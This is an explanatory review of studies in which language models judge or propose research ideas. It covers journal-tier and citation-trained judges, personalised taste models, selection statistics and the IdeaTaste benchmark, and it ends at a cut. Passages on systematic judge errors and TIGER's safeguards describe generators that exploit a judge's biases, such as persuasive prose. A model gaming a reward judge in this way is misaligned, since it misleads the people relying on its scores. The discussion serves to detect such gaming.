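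Gong and colleagues sorted the journals of eight social-science fields into four tiers. In management, where two of them are specialists, they placed 19 journals themselves, including *Academy of Management Journal* in the top tier and *Journal of Managerial Psychology* in the bottom one. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against impact factors and the ranking lists that tenure committees use. The team then gave each article the tier of its journal.

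A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words. It was instructed to state the problem, question, approach and claimed contribution as the authors presented them, to leave out the results, the journal and the authors' names, and not to make a weak idea sound better. Some pitches still revealed results. One, about whether listing video gaming on a CV affects a job applicant's chances, ends by mentioning "actual hiring biases". Another says that the study's contribution is to reveal the dark side of being motivated by one's family.

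The model in training reads a pitch and answers with one word: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log *p*(correct tier | pitch)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four words has a loss of 1.39. If it gives the correct word a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. The loss covers only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write pitches.

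Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three inexpensive models separately for each field. The whole set required about $80 in OpenAI fees and 72 hours of computing on one A100 data-centre chip.

| Field | Training pitches | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2,476 | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 5,593 | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 2,587 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
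| Sociology | 2,094 | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 4,479 | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 2,931 | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 4,550 | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 2,251 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Gong and colleagues used the test pitches to pick the best model for each field, which slightly inflates the scores in the third column. But the effect is clear, since fine-tuning raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and field, by 35 points on average.

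### Against the experts in management

The best management model was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It put 59.2% of the 120 pitches in the right tier. The majority vote of 48 editors and board members was right for 41.6%, and eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%.

The experts had some disadvantages. Each pitch received only about three votes, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches with tied votes. The median expert spent about 15 minutes on eight pitches. The survey also asked experts how good each idea was, while the model had learned to predict where it was published, so an editor who thought a leading journal had printed a mediocre idea would count as wrong. More votes made little difference, though. A panel of 174 junior researchers gave each pitch about 21 votes, and its majority was right 40.8% of the time.

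Knowing where the boundaries between tiers lie also helps on the four-tier test. The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others, but they drew the boundaries in different places. Fine-tuning helps much less when the task is to choose the better of two pitches, which doesn't require any boundaries. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. Much of what the model learned from fine-tuning was therefore where the boundaries lie in a field, though it also got better at ranking pitches.

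### When to trust the fine-tuned models

Every fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, average accuracy was 94.6%, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Gong and colleagues suggest that journals could decide such cases quickly and save reviewers' time for the rest. These figures are rough because a tenth of the test is only 20 pitches in most fields and 12 in management.

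In management, the models' average probability was only 0.067 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, the smallest gap of the eight fields. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in that field, had an expected calibration error of 0.358, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4.1-nano. The experts were also about as confident when they were wrong, averaging 3.46 out of 5, as when they were right, averaging 3.58.

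Little of what the models learned in one field carried over to others. After training on management alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% on the other seven fields, and the three smaller models averaged 32% to 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% over all eight fields without fine-tuning. In economics, the management-trained GPT-4.1 scored 43.5%, one point below Gemini.

The training also goes out of date. Gong and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the recent pitches. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% after training on recent articles, and it rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have. The researchers think the standard for top journals has risen as submissions have grown. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the drop.

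Shortening the pitches to 40–60 words lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 55.0% to 49.2% and GPT-4.1-nano's from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model must have depended heavily on details or phrasing in the longer text.

### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues built their training pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint archive arXiv, dating from 2024 or earlier. They matched papers from the same subfield and about the same date. A pair qualified if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 don't, because the gap is only 20%. Of the 720,341 pairs, 83% are in physics.

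The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names one paper. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other. Here the model answers eight times. Answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The method then calculates how much better each answer was than the rest of its group, which is called its advantage:

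*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does this by maximising the average, over the eight answers, of

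min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The ratio *ρ*ᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. Tong and colleagues set *ε* to 0.20 for the lower limit and 0.25 for the upper one. Once a good answer has become 1.25 times as likely, making it more likely still earns nothing, so one lucky batch of answers can't change the model very much.

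Training raised Qwen3-30B's order-swap score on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. Without special training, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, MiniMax-M3 78.5% and GLM-5.1 76.4%. The trained model's 11-pair lead over GPT-5.4 is within chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). A fairly small open model therefore did about as well as a commercial frontier model, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

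Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on material unlike its training data.

| Test | Pairs | Qwen3-30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR papers, labelled by review score | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
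| Papers labelled by online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The third row is the best evidence against contamination, because the judge still performed well even though Alibaba released the underlying model in July 2025, before any of those papers existed. The ICLR pairs are easier than they look because they match submissions from the top tenth of ratings with submissions from the bottom tenth. The gain on biology is nine pairs.

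The gains partly transferred to new fields. A version trained only on computer-science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. The version trained on all fields reached 81.2% on physics.

### A second model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues next used a trained judge to teach another model to come up with ideas. The second model reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up, also written as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals, and the judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. A proposal's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats:

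*r*ᵢ = (number of wins) / (*G* − 1)

With a group size *G* of eight, a proposal that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or 0.71. The rest of the training is the same as for the judge. Ranking proposals against each other avoids having to rate an idea on its own, for which there is no agreed scale.

Two models trained on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 were compared with their untrained versions on 200 test papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which version's proposal would attract more citations. The larger trained model won 81.5% of the votes and the smaller won 76.5%.

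Most of that gain didn't depend on learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the larger model's training with an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, which had not been trained on citation pairs, the larger model still won 73.0% of the time. The citation-trained judge added eight or nine percentage points on these papers and about twelve on a set of later ones. Against proposals written by the three voting models, the trained model won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

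### Why reasoning helped in one study and not in the other

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before choosing a tier. This approach scored 40.3% in management, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% for models trained directly on the labels. Mule and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction when they trained a judge on benchmark results. GPT-5.5, without fine-tuning, also did slightly worse on the pitches when it reasoned at length (31.2% against 32.3%).

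Gong and colleagues think editors' standards are tacit. People in a field can recognise a strong paper without being able to say what makes it strong, and earlier psychological research found that putting reasons into words can make people's preferences worse. A model that learns from examples doesn't need those reasons, unlike a model that must reach its verdict by argument.

Their training setup may explain part of the gap, though. The reward was 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 otherwise, and the model got nothing if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its final answer. If a model has no idea which of the four tiers is right, answering "strong" gets an average reward of 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.40, because "strong" has a neighbour on each side. Answering "exceptional", which has only one neighbour, gets 0.325. The reward therefore pushes an unsure model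 towards the middle tiers, while the test counts only exact matches.

Direct training is also more informative when there are few examples, because it shows the model the right answer for every pitch, including answers it would never have given. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model happens to produce, and Gong and colleagues had to add hints for the hardest pitches during training. The directly trained models were also scored differently, on their most probable tier, while the 40.3% is an average over eight sampled answers. Sampled answers are usually right less often than the most probable one.

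Tong and colleagues' judge learned well while reasoning, but it had about 160 times as many examples and only two possible answers. Training the larger versions took 128 GPUs. They report no version trained directly on the labels, so we can't tell from their results whether the reasoning helped.

### What tiers and citations reward

Journal tiers and citation counts depend on topic, fashion and reputation as well as on the quality of the idea, so a model trained on them could score well by learning which topics each journal publishes.

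In some fields, the journal lists make it easy to guess a pitch's tier from its topic or format. The second tier in psychology has only four journals, including *Psychological Methods* and *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. The bottom tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. Two of the four top-tier journals, *Psychological Bulletin* and *Annual Review of Psychology*, mostly publish reviews of existing research. A model could learn to rate a pitch about statistical methods as strong, a pitch about infants as limited and a survey of earlier studies as exceptional. It would often be right without judging any idea, which may be one reason psychology was the easiest field.

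The economics results fit the same explanation. The best model was right 97% of the time when it rated a pitch fair and 91% of the time when it rated one limited. Those two tiers contain many specialist journals, on subjects such as health, population, agriculture and culture. But the model identified only 46% of the pitches from the five leading general journals. Those journals cover all of economics, so a pitch's topic reveals less about its tier.

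Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't be enough to explain the results, because models without fine-tuning scored close to chance even though their training data probably covered journal prestige. This is unconvincing, because only the fine-tuning examples show a model that these particular lists put environmental psychology in the second tier. The 40-word versions of the pitches don't rule out surface cues either, because they are long enough to reveal a topic. Gong and colleagues flagged the review journals for separate checks but kept them in the main test. They accept that a model trained on tiers may learn journals' preference for incremental work and established approaches.

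There is also weak evidence that the fine-tuned models did not learn what the experts know. On the 89 management pitches with a clear expert vote, the experts, the best pair of fine-tuned models, or both picked the right tier 77.5% of the time. Given their accuracies, that figure would be about 77% if their mistakes were unrelated. If the models had absorbed the experts' shared taste, the two should have been right on the same pitches more often, which would have lowered the combined figure. But three votes per pitch is a noisy measure of that taste.

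Tong and colleagues tested directly for the effects of topic and reputation. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same subfield. Another used 245 pairs on closely related topics, selected by textual similarity. Training improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Some of the gain on the main test therefore probably came from topic and reputation, and the rest from finer differences between the papers.

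The judge could still be learning what is fashionable within a topic. Tong and colleagues print its reasoning for one correct verdict, in which it preferred *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a training algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team, to a paper on generating varied training instructions. It chose the algorithm because optimisation methods stay relevant for longer than data methods. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a mediocre optimisation paper.

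Both training sets also consist entirely of finished, released work, so neither judge was trained on ideas that failed and were never released. The citation judge is given abstracts of finished papers, which usually state the results. It is also used on proposals that have no results yet, but these tests don't show that its skill carries over to them.

Nobody has carried out the second model's proposals, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the voting by noting that the three voters' majority picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But people may judge ideas differently after carrying them out, as happened with the model-written ideas that Si and colleagues had researchers test. For now, the win rates show that the model learned to write proposals that other language models expect to attract citations.

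### One researcher's taste

Even an accurate model of a field's preferences would miss where an individual scientist disagrees with the field. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn those differences from 15 comparisons per person. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality, and weights the criteria differently for each researcher. If proposal A is one level higher than B on novelty and two levels lower on generality, a researcher who gives novelty a weight of 3 and generality a weight of 1 prefers A (3 − 2 = +1), while one who gives both a weight of 1 prefers B (1 − 2 = −1).

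The system first learns a general set of starting weights. During this stage, a teacher model corrects the scoring instructions using what happened after each proposal, such as follow-up work and citations. The system itself is given only the proposal. The researcher's own comparisons then adjust the weights and can add rules for special cases.

Seven quantum-computing researchers each judged ten further pairs. The system scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and pairs on which the researcher felt sure count for more. The best of eight other methods scored 0.642, and putting the 15 comparisons into GPT-5.5's prompt gave 0.479. The general setting alone scored 0.680, so the personal adjustment improved the result by about one of the 70 test pairs. When Fan and colleagues started from the citation-trained judge of Tong and colleagues instead, they got 0.644 after personal adjustment.

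Two of the researchers did make opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the full system recovered more of those conflicts than adjusting the weights alone did. Fan and colleagues then ran a live trial with 20 researchers from four fields. When the system and a plain GPT-5.5 prompt ranked proposals differently, users engaged more with the system's choice in 68.4% of cases, excluding ties. The plain prompt had neither the general setting nor the personal one, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

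Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data on fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 model-written ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models acting as researchers gave the same ideas seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, which added up to a rating from 0 to 700. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested it on ideas for new research requests. The figures below show how often a reward model picked the idea in a pair that the PhD researcher had rated higher.

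| Reward model trained on ratings by | Matches first PhD researcher | Matches second PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Second PhD researcher | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each student's own reward model predicted their preferences best, but the other student's came within two to five points. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to both students, while Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences were almost useless for predicting either student's. Some of what the reward models had in common may just be recognising the stronger models' writing, which could have helped a lot because the five ideas for each request came from five different models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol.

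Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator. To stop the generator from earning rewards through persuasive prose, another model first rewrote every idea in neutral language, and a separate judge subtracted points for ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to earlier work. The students compared the generators' ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One preferred the personalised idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Someone choosing at random would reach at least 19 about one time in ten. At one minute per idea, the ratings behind these results would have taken each student more than 33 hours.

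## What an imperfect judge is worth when choosing among many ideas

A laboratory with 100 proposals and money for one wants to know how good its chosen proposal is likely to be. A simple statistical model can estimate this from the judge's pairwise accuracy.

### From accuracy to value

Suppose every idea has a true value and a score from the judge, and both follow bell curves. Measure each in standard deviations (SD) from its average. If scores and true values have a correlation of *r*, then

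value = *r* × score + an error unrelated to the score

Now take two random ideas. The judge picks the better one if the difference in score and the difference in value have the same sign. These two differences also have a correlation of *r*. After a suitable rescaling, their possible combinations form a circular cloud around zero, with every direction equally likely. The line where the scores tie and the line where the values tie cross at an angle of arccos(*r*), and the judge is wrong in the two wedges between them. The wedges cover a share arccos(*r*)/π of the circle, so

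pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(*r*)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Wuensch (*CL*, 2015) credits this formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (*Common language effect size for correlations*, 2019) apply the same idea to the heights of fathers and sons, which have a correlation of 0.40. If one father is taller than another, his son has a 63% chance of being taller than the other's son.

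Solving for *r* gives *r* = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)), so 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75.

The laboratory funds the idea with the highest score. The error averages zero, so that idea's expected value is *r* times the expected highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 SD above the mean, so the funded idea's expected value is about 0.8 SD above the mean with the 60% judge and 1.9 SD with the 77% judge.

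| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation *r* | Best-scored of 10 ideas | Of 100 | Of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.24 SD | 0.39 SD | 0.51 SD |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 SD | 0.77 SD | 1.00 SD |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 SD | 1.47 SD | 1.91 SD |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 SD | 1.88 SD | 2.43 SD |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.54 SD | 2.51 SD | 3.24 SD |

The best model on TASTE scored 60%, and the human agreement rate was 77%. When choosing from 100 ideas, a judge that scores 60% does slightly worse than a perfect judge choosing from three, and a judge that scores 77% does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from 20. The 60% judge would pick a worse-than-average idea about one time in five, and the 77% judge about one time in 200.

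Generating more ideas is a poor substitute for better judgement. To do as well as the 77% judge does with 100 ideas, the 60% judge would have to choose from roughly a billion.

The drug industry may have run into this problem. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, although chemists could make and test far more molecules. In their simulations, raising the correlation between a laboratory screen and the results in patients by 0.1 often helped more than testing ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, testing more molecules hardly helped. They hypothesize that the industry's screens have become less predictive on average.

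### Why the real gains are probably smaller

The formula assumes random pairs, but TASTE includes only pairs that a rater scored at least two points apart, and large differences are easier to spot. Two random ideas differ in true value by 1.1 SD on average. If every pair in a test differed by 2 SD, a judge that got 60% of them right would have a correlation of 0.18 with true value. It would be right on about 56% of random pairs, and the idea it picked from 100 would be, on average, 0.44 SD better than a random one. A judge that got 77% right on the same test would be right on about 65% of random pairs, and its pick would be 1.16 SD better.

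The labels are also opinions, so the table measures gains in expert approval. Suppose a judge's scores correlate 0.75 with experts' opinions, and those opinions correlate 0.5 with how projects turn out. If the scores contain no information about outcomes beyond what is in the experts' opinions, their correlation with outcomes is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, and the gain from choosing among 100 ideas falls from 1.88 to 0.94 SD. Random mistakes by the raters, however, make a judge look worse than it is.

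Sampling error matters as much as either of these. The interval around the best TASTE score runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a gain of zero to 1.5 SD.

### When good ideas are rare

Many laboratories would use a judge to filter which ideas deserve a closer look. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 ideas are good, and the filter correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. It passes 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so only 17% of the 230 ideas that pass are good.

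The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an idea is good start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Passing the filter multiplies these odds by the share of good ideas that pass divided by the share of bad ideas that pass. Here that is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 19. A second filter of the same quality raises them to 16 to 19, which means that 46% of the remaining ideas are good, but only 32 of the original 50 good ideas are left.

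That works only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. A second filter that made the same mistakes as the first would pass the same 230 ideas. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates, if its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with the outcome. They also found that one very good test can beat several mediocre ones. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success it found, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 needed 70.

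### Errors that a larger search finds

So far, this section has treated the judge's errors as random. Such errors weaken selection, but averaging scores from several judges can reduce them. If ten judges each have a correlation of 0.31 with true value and their errors are unrelated, their average score has a correlation of 0.72. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the judges learned from similar data, the average of ten reaches only 0.40, and the average of an unlimited number would reach 0.42.

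A systematic error is more dangerous, because the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of idea, and a larger search is more likely to include ideas of that kind. Model judges' preference for confident wording could work this way. Suppose 1% of ideas have a hidden mistake that makes them worthless, but read so well that the judge scores them 4 SD above the rest on average. The judge then picks a worthless idea about 9% of the time when choosing among 10 ideas, about 60% of the time among 100, and over 99% of the time among 1,000. A larger search therefore makes this judge's choices worse, even if the judge ranks all the other ideas perfectly.

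Training a model to score well with a judge makes the search more likely to find the judge's systematic errors, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates. One check is to have someone assess the judge's top-rated ideas without using its scores. If those ideas are much worse than the judge's usual accuracy would predict, the search has probably found a systematic error.

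### The optimiser's curse

The idea a judge rates highest will usually look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is probably one that was too high by chance.

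Their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with an SD of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The choice did no harm, since all three options were equally good, but a budget based on the estimate would be wrong.

The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. When they are one SD apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are two SD apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. The original paper reported disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

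When a weak judge scores 100 ideas, the highest score greatly overstates the value of the idea that gets it. Suppose each score is the idea's true value plus random noise. If the judge's pairwise accuracy is 60%, the standard deviation of the noise is about three times the standard deviation (SD) of the true values. Measured in SDs of the true values, the highest score will average 8.1 SD above the mean idea, but the idea that gets it will average only 0.77 SD above the mean. For the 77% judge, the figures are 3.34 and 1.88.

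Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with prior knowledge of ideas of that kind. In this model, this means multiplying the estimate's distance from the average by *r*². For the 60% judge, *r*² is about 0.095, so 8.1 becomes 0.77.

Correcting scores for noise doesn't change their order if all are equally noisy, but it can if some are noisier than others. Suppose idea A is estimated at 2 SD with noise of 0.5 SD, and idea B at 3 SD with noise of 2 SD. The correction multiplies A's estimate by 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, giving 1.6, and B's by 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, giving 0.6, so A is the better choice. A laboratory that doesn't correct its estimates will tend to favour the ideas it knows least about.

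The correction requires knowing how much true values vary and how noisy the scores are. Both are hard to measure for research ideas because researchers carry out so few of them. Companies that run many experiments have better data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a related correction reduced this bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

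### Combining people and models

Averaging helps most when errors are unrelated, so a human expert may be a better partner for a model than a second model would be. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, using 100 BrainBench questions, which ask which of two neuroscience abstracts reports the real result. They had 503 answers from 171 experts and answers from three Llama 2 models released in 2023. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts.

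Their method gives each team member a number for every question. Its size is the member's confidence and its sign shows which abstract the member chose. For one person and one model, the team's verdict comes from

log-odds of the first abstract = *β*₀ + *β*ₕ*x*ₕ + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₘ are the two signed confidences. The weights *β* come from questions with known answers, and the researchers tested each question with weights fitted on the other 99. Someone who is often right, and more often right when confident, gets a larger weight.

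Adding a human improved every team of models. A human and a model also did better than two models, whose mistakes were more alike. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the choices, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

In the 2024 preprint by Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, about the same as the experts' overall accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the two disagree, the best rule is to follow the expert if the expert is highly confident, which happened in 29% of answers, and the model otherwise. The team would then be right about 73% of the time. Without the confidence ratings, the team would have no reason to prefer either side in a disagreement and would stay at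 70%.

A gain of three points is modest, and a more capable model might leave less room for one. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not far ahead of the experts, because a human can't improve on a model that is never wrong. In a second test, on recognising objects in distorted images, adding a human to the image-recognition programs also helped, but weighting by confidence made no difference to those teams. The weighting made teams of two programs less accurate, because the programs gave high probabilities to nearly everything.

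### Triage by confidence

A laboratory can also let the judge decide the ideas it is confident about and send the rest to people. Suppose a judge is confident about 300 of 1,000 ideas, and is right on 95% of those and 62% of the other 700. People then read only 700 ideas, and the judge makes about 15 mistakes on the 300 it decides. A judge with the same overall accuracy of 72%, but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, would make about 84 mistakes on its 300 confident cases.

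The fine-tuned journal-tier models are closer to the first judge, and the models that predicted laboratory results are like the second.

Triage requires a judge that is, on average, more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A judge that reports 72% confidence on every idea, and is right 72% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives no way to pick out the easy cases. Calibration matters for setting the cutoff. If the judge is calibrated, a laboratory that will accept one mistake in 20 can set the cutoff at 95% confidence. Otherwise, the laboratory has to find the right cutoff by checking the judge on ideas with known outcomes.

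The ideas used to calibrate a judge must resemble the ones the laboratory wants to sort. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, and someone calibrates it on a set in which half the ideas are good. It will then give each idea it approves an 80% chance of being good. But if only 5% of the laboratory's raw ideas are good, only 17% of those it approves will be. Most of these judges learn from published papers, which, unlike raw ideas, have already passed several rounds of selection.

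When good ideas are rare, a weak judge's approvals are unreliable, but its rejections are fairly safe. In the example with 1,000 ideas, the filter rejected 770, and only 10 of those (1.3%) were good. People who read only the other 230 would find 40 of the 50 good ideas with less than a quarter of the reading.

A weak judge is also much more useful for choosing a shortlist than for choosing a single idea. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas out of 100, and the tests reveal their true values. The best of ten random ideas is worth 1.5 SD on average. If the 60% judge chooses the ten, the best is worth about 2.0 SD, compared with 0.77 SD for the judge's top choice.

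The laboratory should still look at some of the rejected ideas. A random tenth of the 770 would contain about one good idea on average, so the laboratory would need several rounds to learn whether the filter keeps rejecting the same kind of good idea.

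## Which research directions models choose themselves

A model acting as a judge picks among ideas that someone else supplies. An AI system that runs its own research also has to decide what to propose, and those decisions show its taste even when nobody asks it to rate ideas.

### Proposals against a year of human papers

The benchmark IdeaTaste, by Zhong and colleagues, covers four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). For each area, the researchers built a library of about 30,000 to 95,000 papers from the literature up to the end of 2025. AI agents built on six language models searched these libraries and wrote proposals in sets of 300. The researchers compared each set with the papers that people released in the same area between January and August 2026, which ranged from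 1,136 in the smallest area to 5,188 in the largest.

The first comparison measures how much the citations of proposals and human papers overlap. If a proposal cites 15 papers, a human paper cites 25 and they share 5, their similarity is 5 divided by the 35 different papers, or 0.14. Each proposal's score is its similarity to the closest human paper, and each human paper's score is its similarity to the closest proposal. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. If the proposals all imitate work in one small area, they might average 0.20 and the human papers 0.02, for an overall score of about 0.04.

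For the second comparison, which is of ideas, a language model summarises every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and marks the headings under which the paper matches at least one of them. A match counts for more under headings where human papers rarely match each other. In machine-learning systems, 28% of human papers share their problem with another human paper, but only 4% share their approach, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

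Even human papers cover only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas on this measure, and the researchers use that figure as the human level. On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no set of proposals reached half the human level on either.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents doing automated research on assigned topics matched human papers on the problem more often than on the solution. They matched the problem of 3.4% of the papers, the approach of 0.4% and the research plan of 0.1%. The human papers matched each other's problems 19.1% of the time, approaches 4.5% and plans 3.0%.

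One of the printed cases concerns language models made of many "experts", only some of which fit in a small device's fast memory. Loading the others is slow. The method in the human paper retrains the part of the model that selects experts so that it reuses recent ones. One agent proposed nearly the same thing. Another proposed guessing from the topic of the prompt which experts the model would need and loading them in advance. The second proposal is counted as not matching the paper's approach, though nobody has shown that it would work worse.

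### Why more agents didn't help

A set of 300 proposals is much smaller than a year of human papers, which makes it harder for the agents to reach the human level of matching. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, making the sets 3.8 to 17 times larger. Matching rose slowly as the sets grew, then levelled off well below the human level.

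When DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents doing automated research had no assigned topic, their 1,136 proposals covered only 36 different task labels, compared with 200 for the same number of human papers. Building a benchmark made up 27% of the agents' method labels and 7% of the humans'. More proposals from the same source mostly add variations on the same tasks and methods.

But repetition can't fully explain why the agents matched so few human ideas. When they received topics and could read each other's earlier proposals, they used 192 task labels, and the labels they missed made up only 5.5% of human task-label use. They still matched barely more human ideas, and the task-method pairs they missed made up about half of human use of such pairs. Each problem allows many approaches, and generating more proposals with one model seldom produces the approaches that people chose.

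### Whether the models had seen the human papers

Four of the six models came out in 2026, so their training data may include some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate. The other two, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished training before 2026. If contamination helped, the newer models should match more human ideas, but they reached 14% of the human level and the two older ones reached 26%.

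That comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the groups differ in more than their training dates. Most of the older pair's lead comes from Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most ideas of all six models and got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. Its proposals may be vaguer, and a vague proposal could match many papers because the model judging matches was told to ignore differences in the level of detail. Three of the newer models also have no stated training cutoff, and their training data may end before most of the human papers appeared.

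A second test avoids these problems by using one model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so it may have seen papers from the first three months but not later ones. Relative to the human level for each period, it did better on the earlier papers in 9 of 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

So contamination probably didn't inflate these scores. This is weak evidence about the tests of model judges, because a judge choosing between two ideas only has to recognise the one it has read about, while an agent would have to reproduce a paper's idea without a prompt that points to it.

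### The next idea after the same earlier papers

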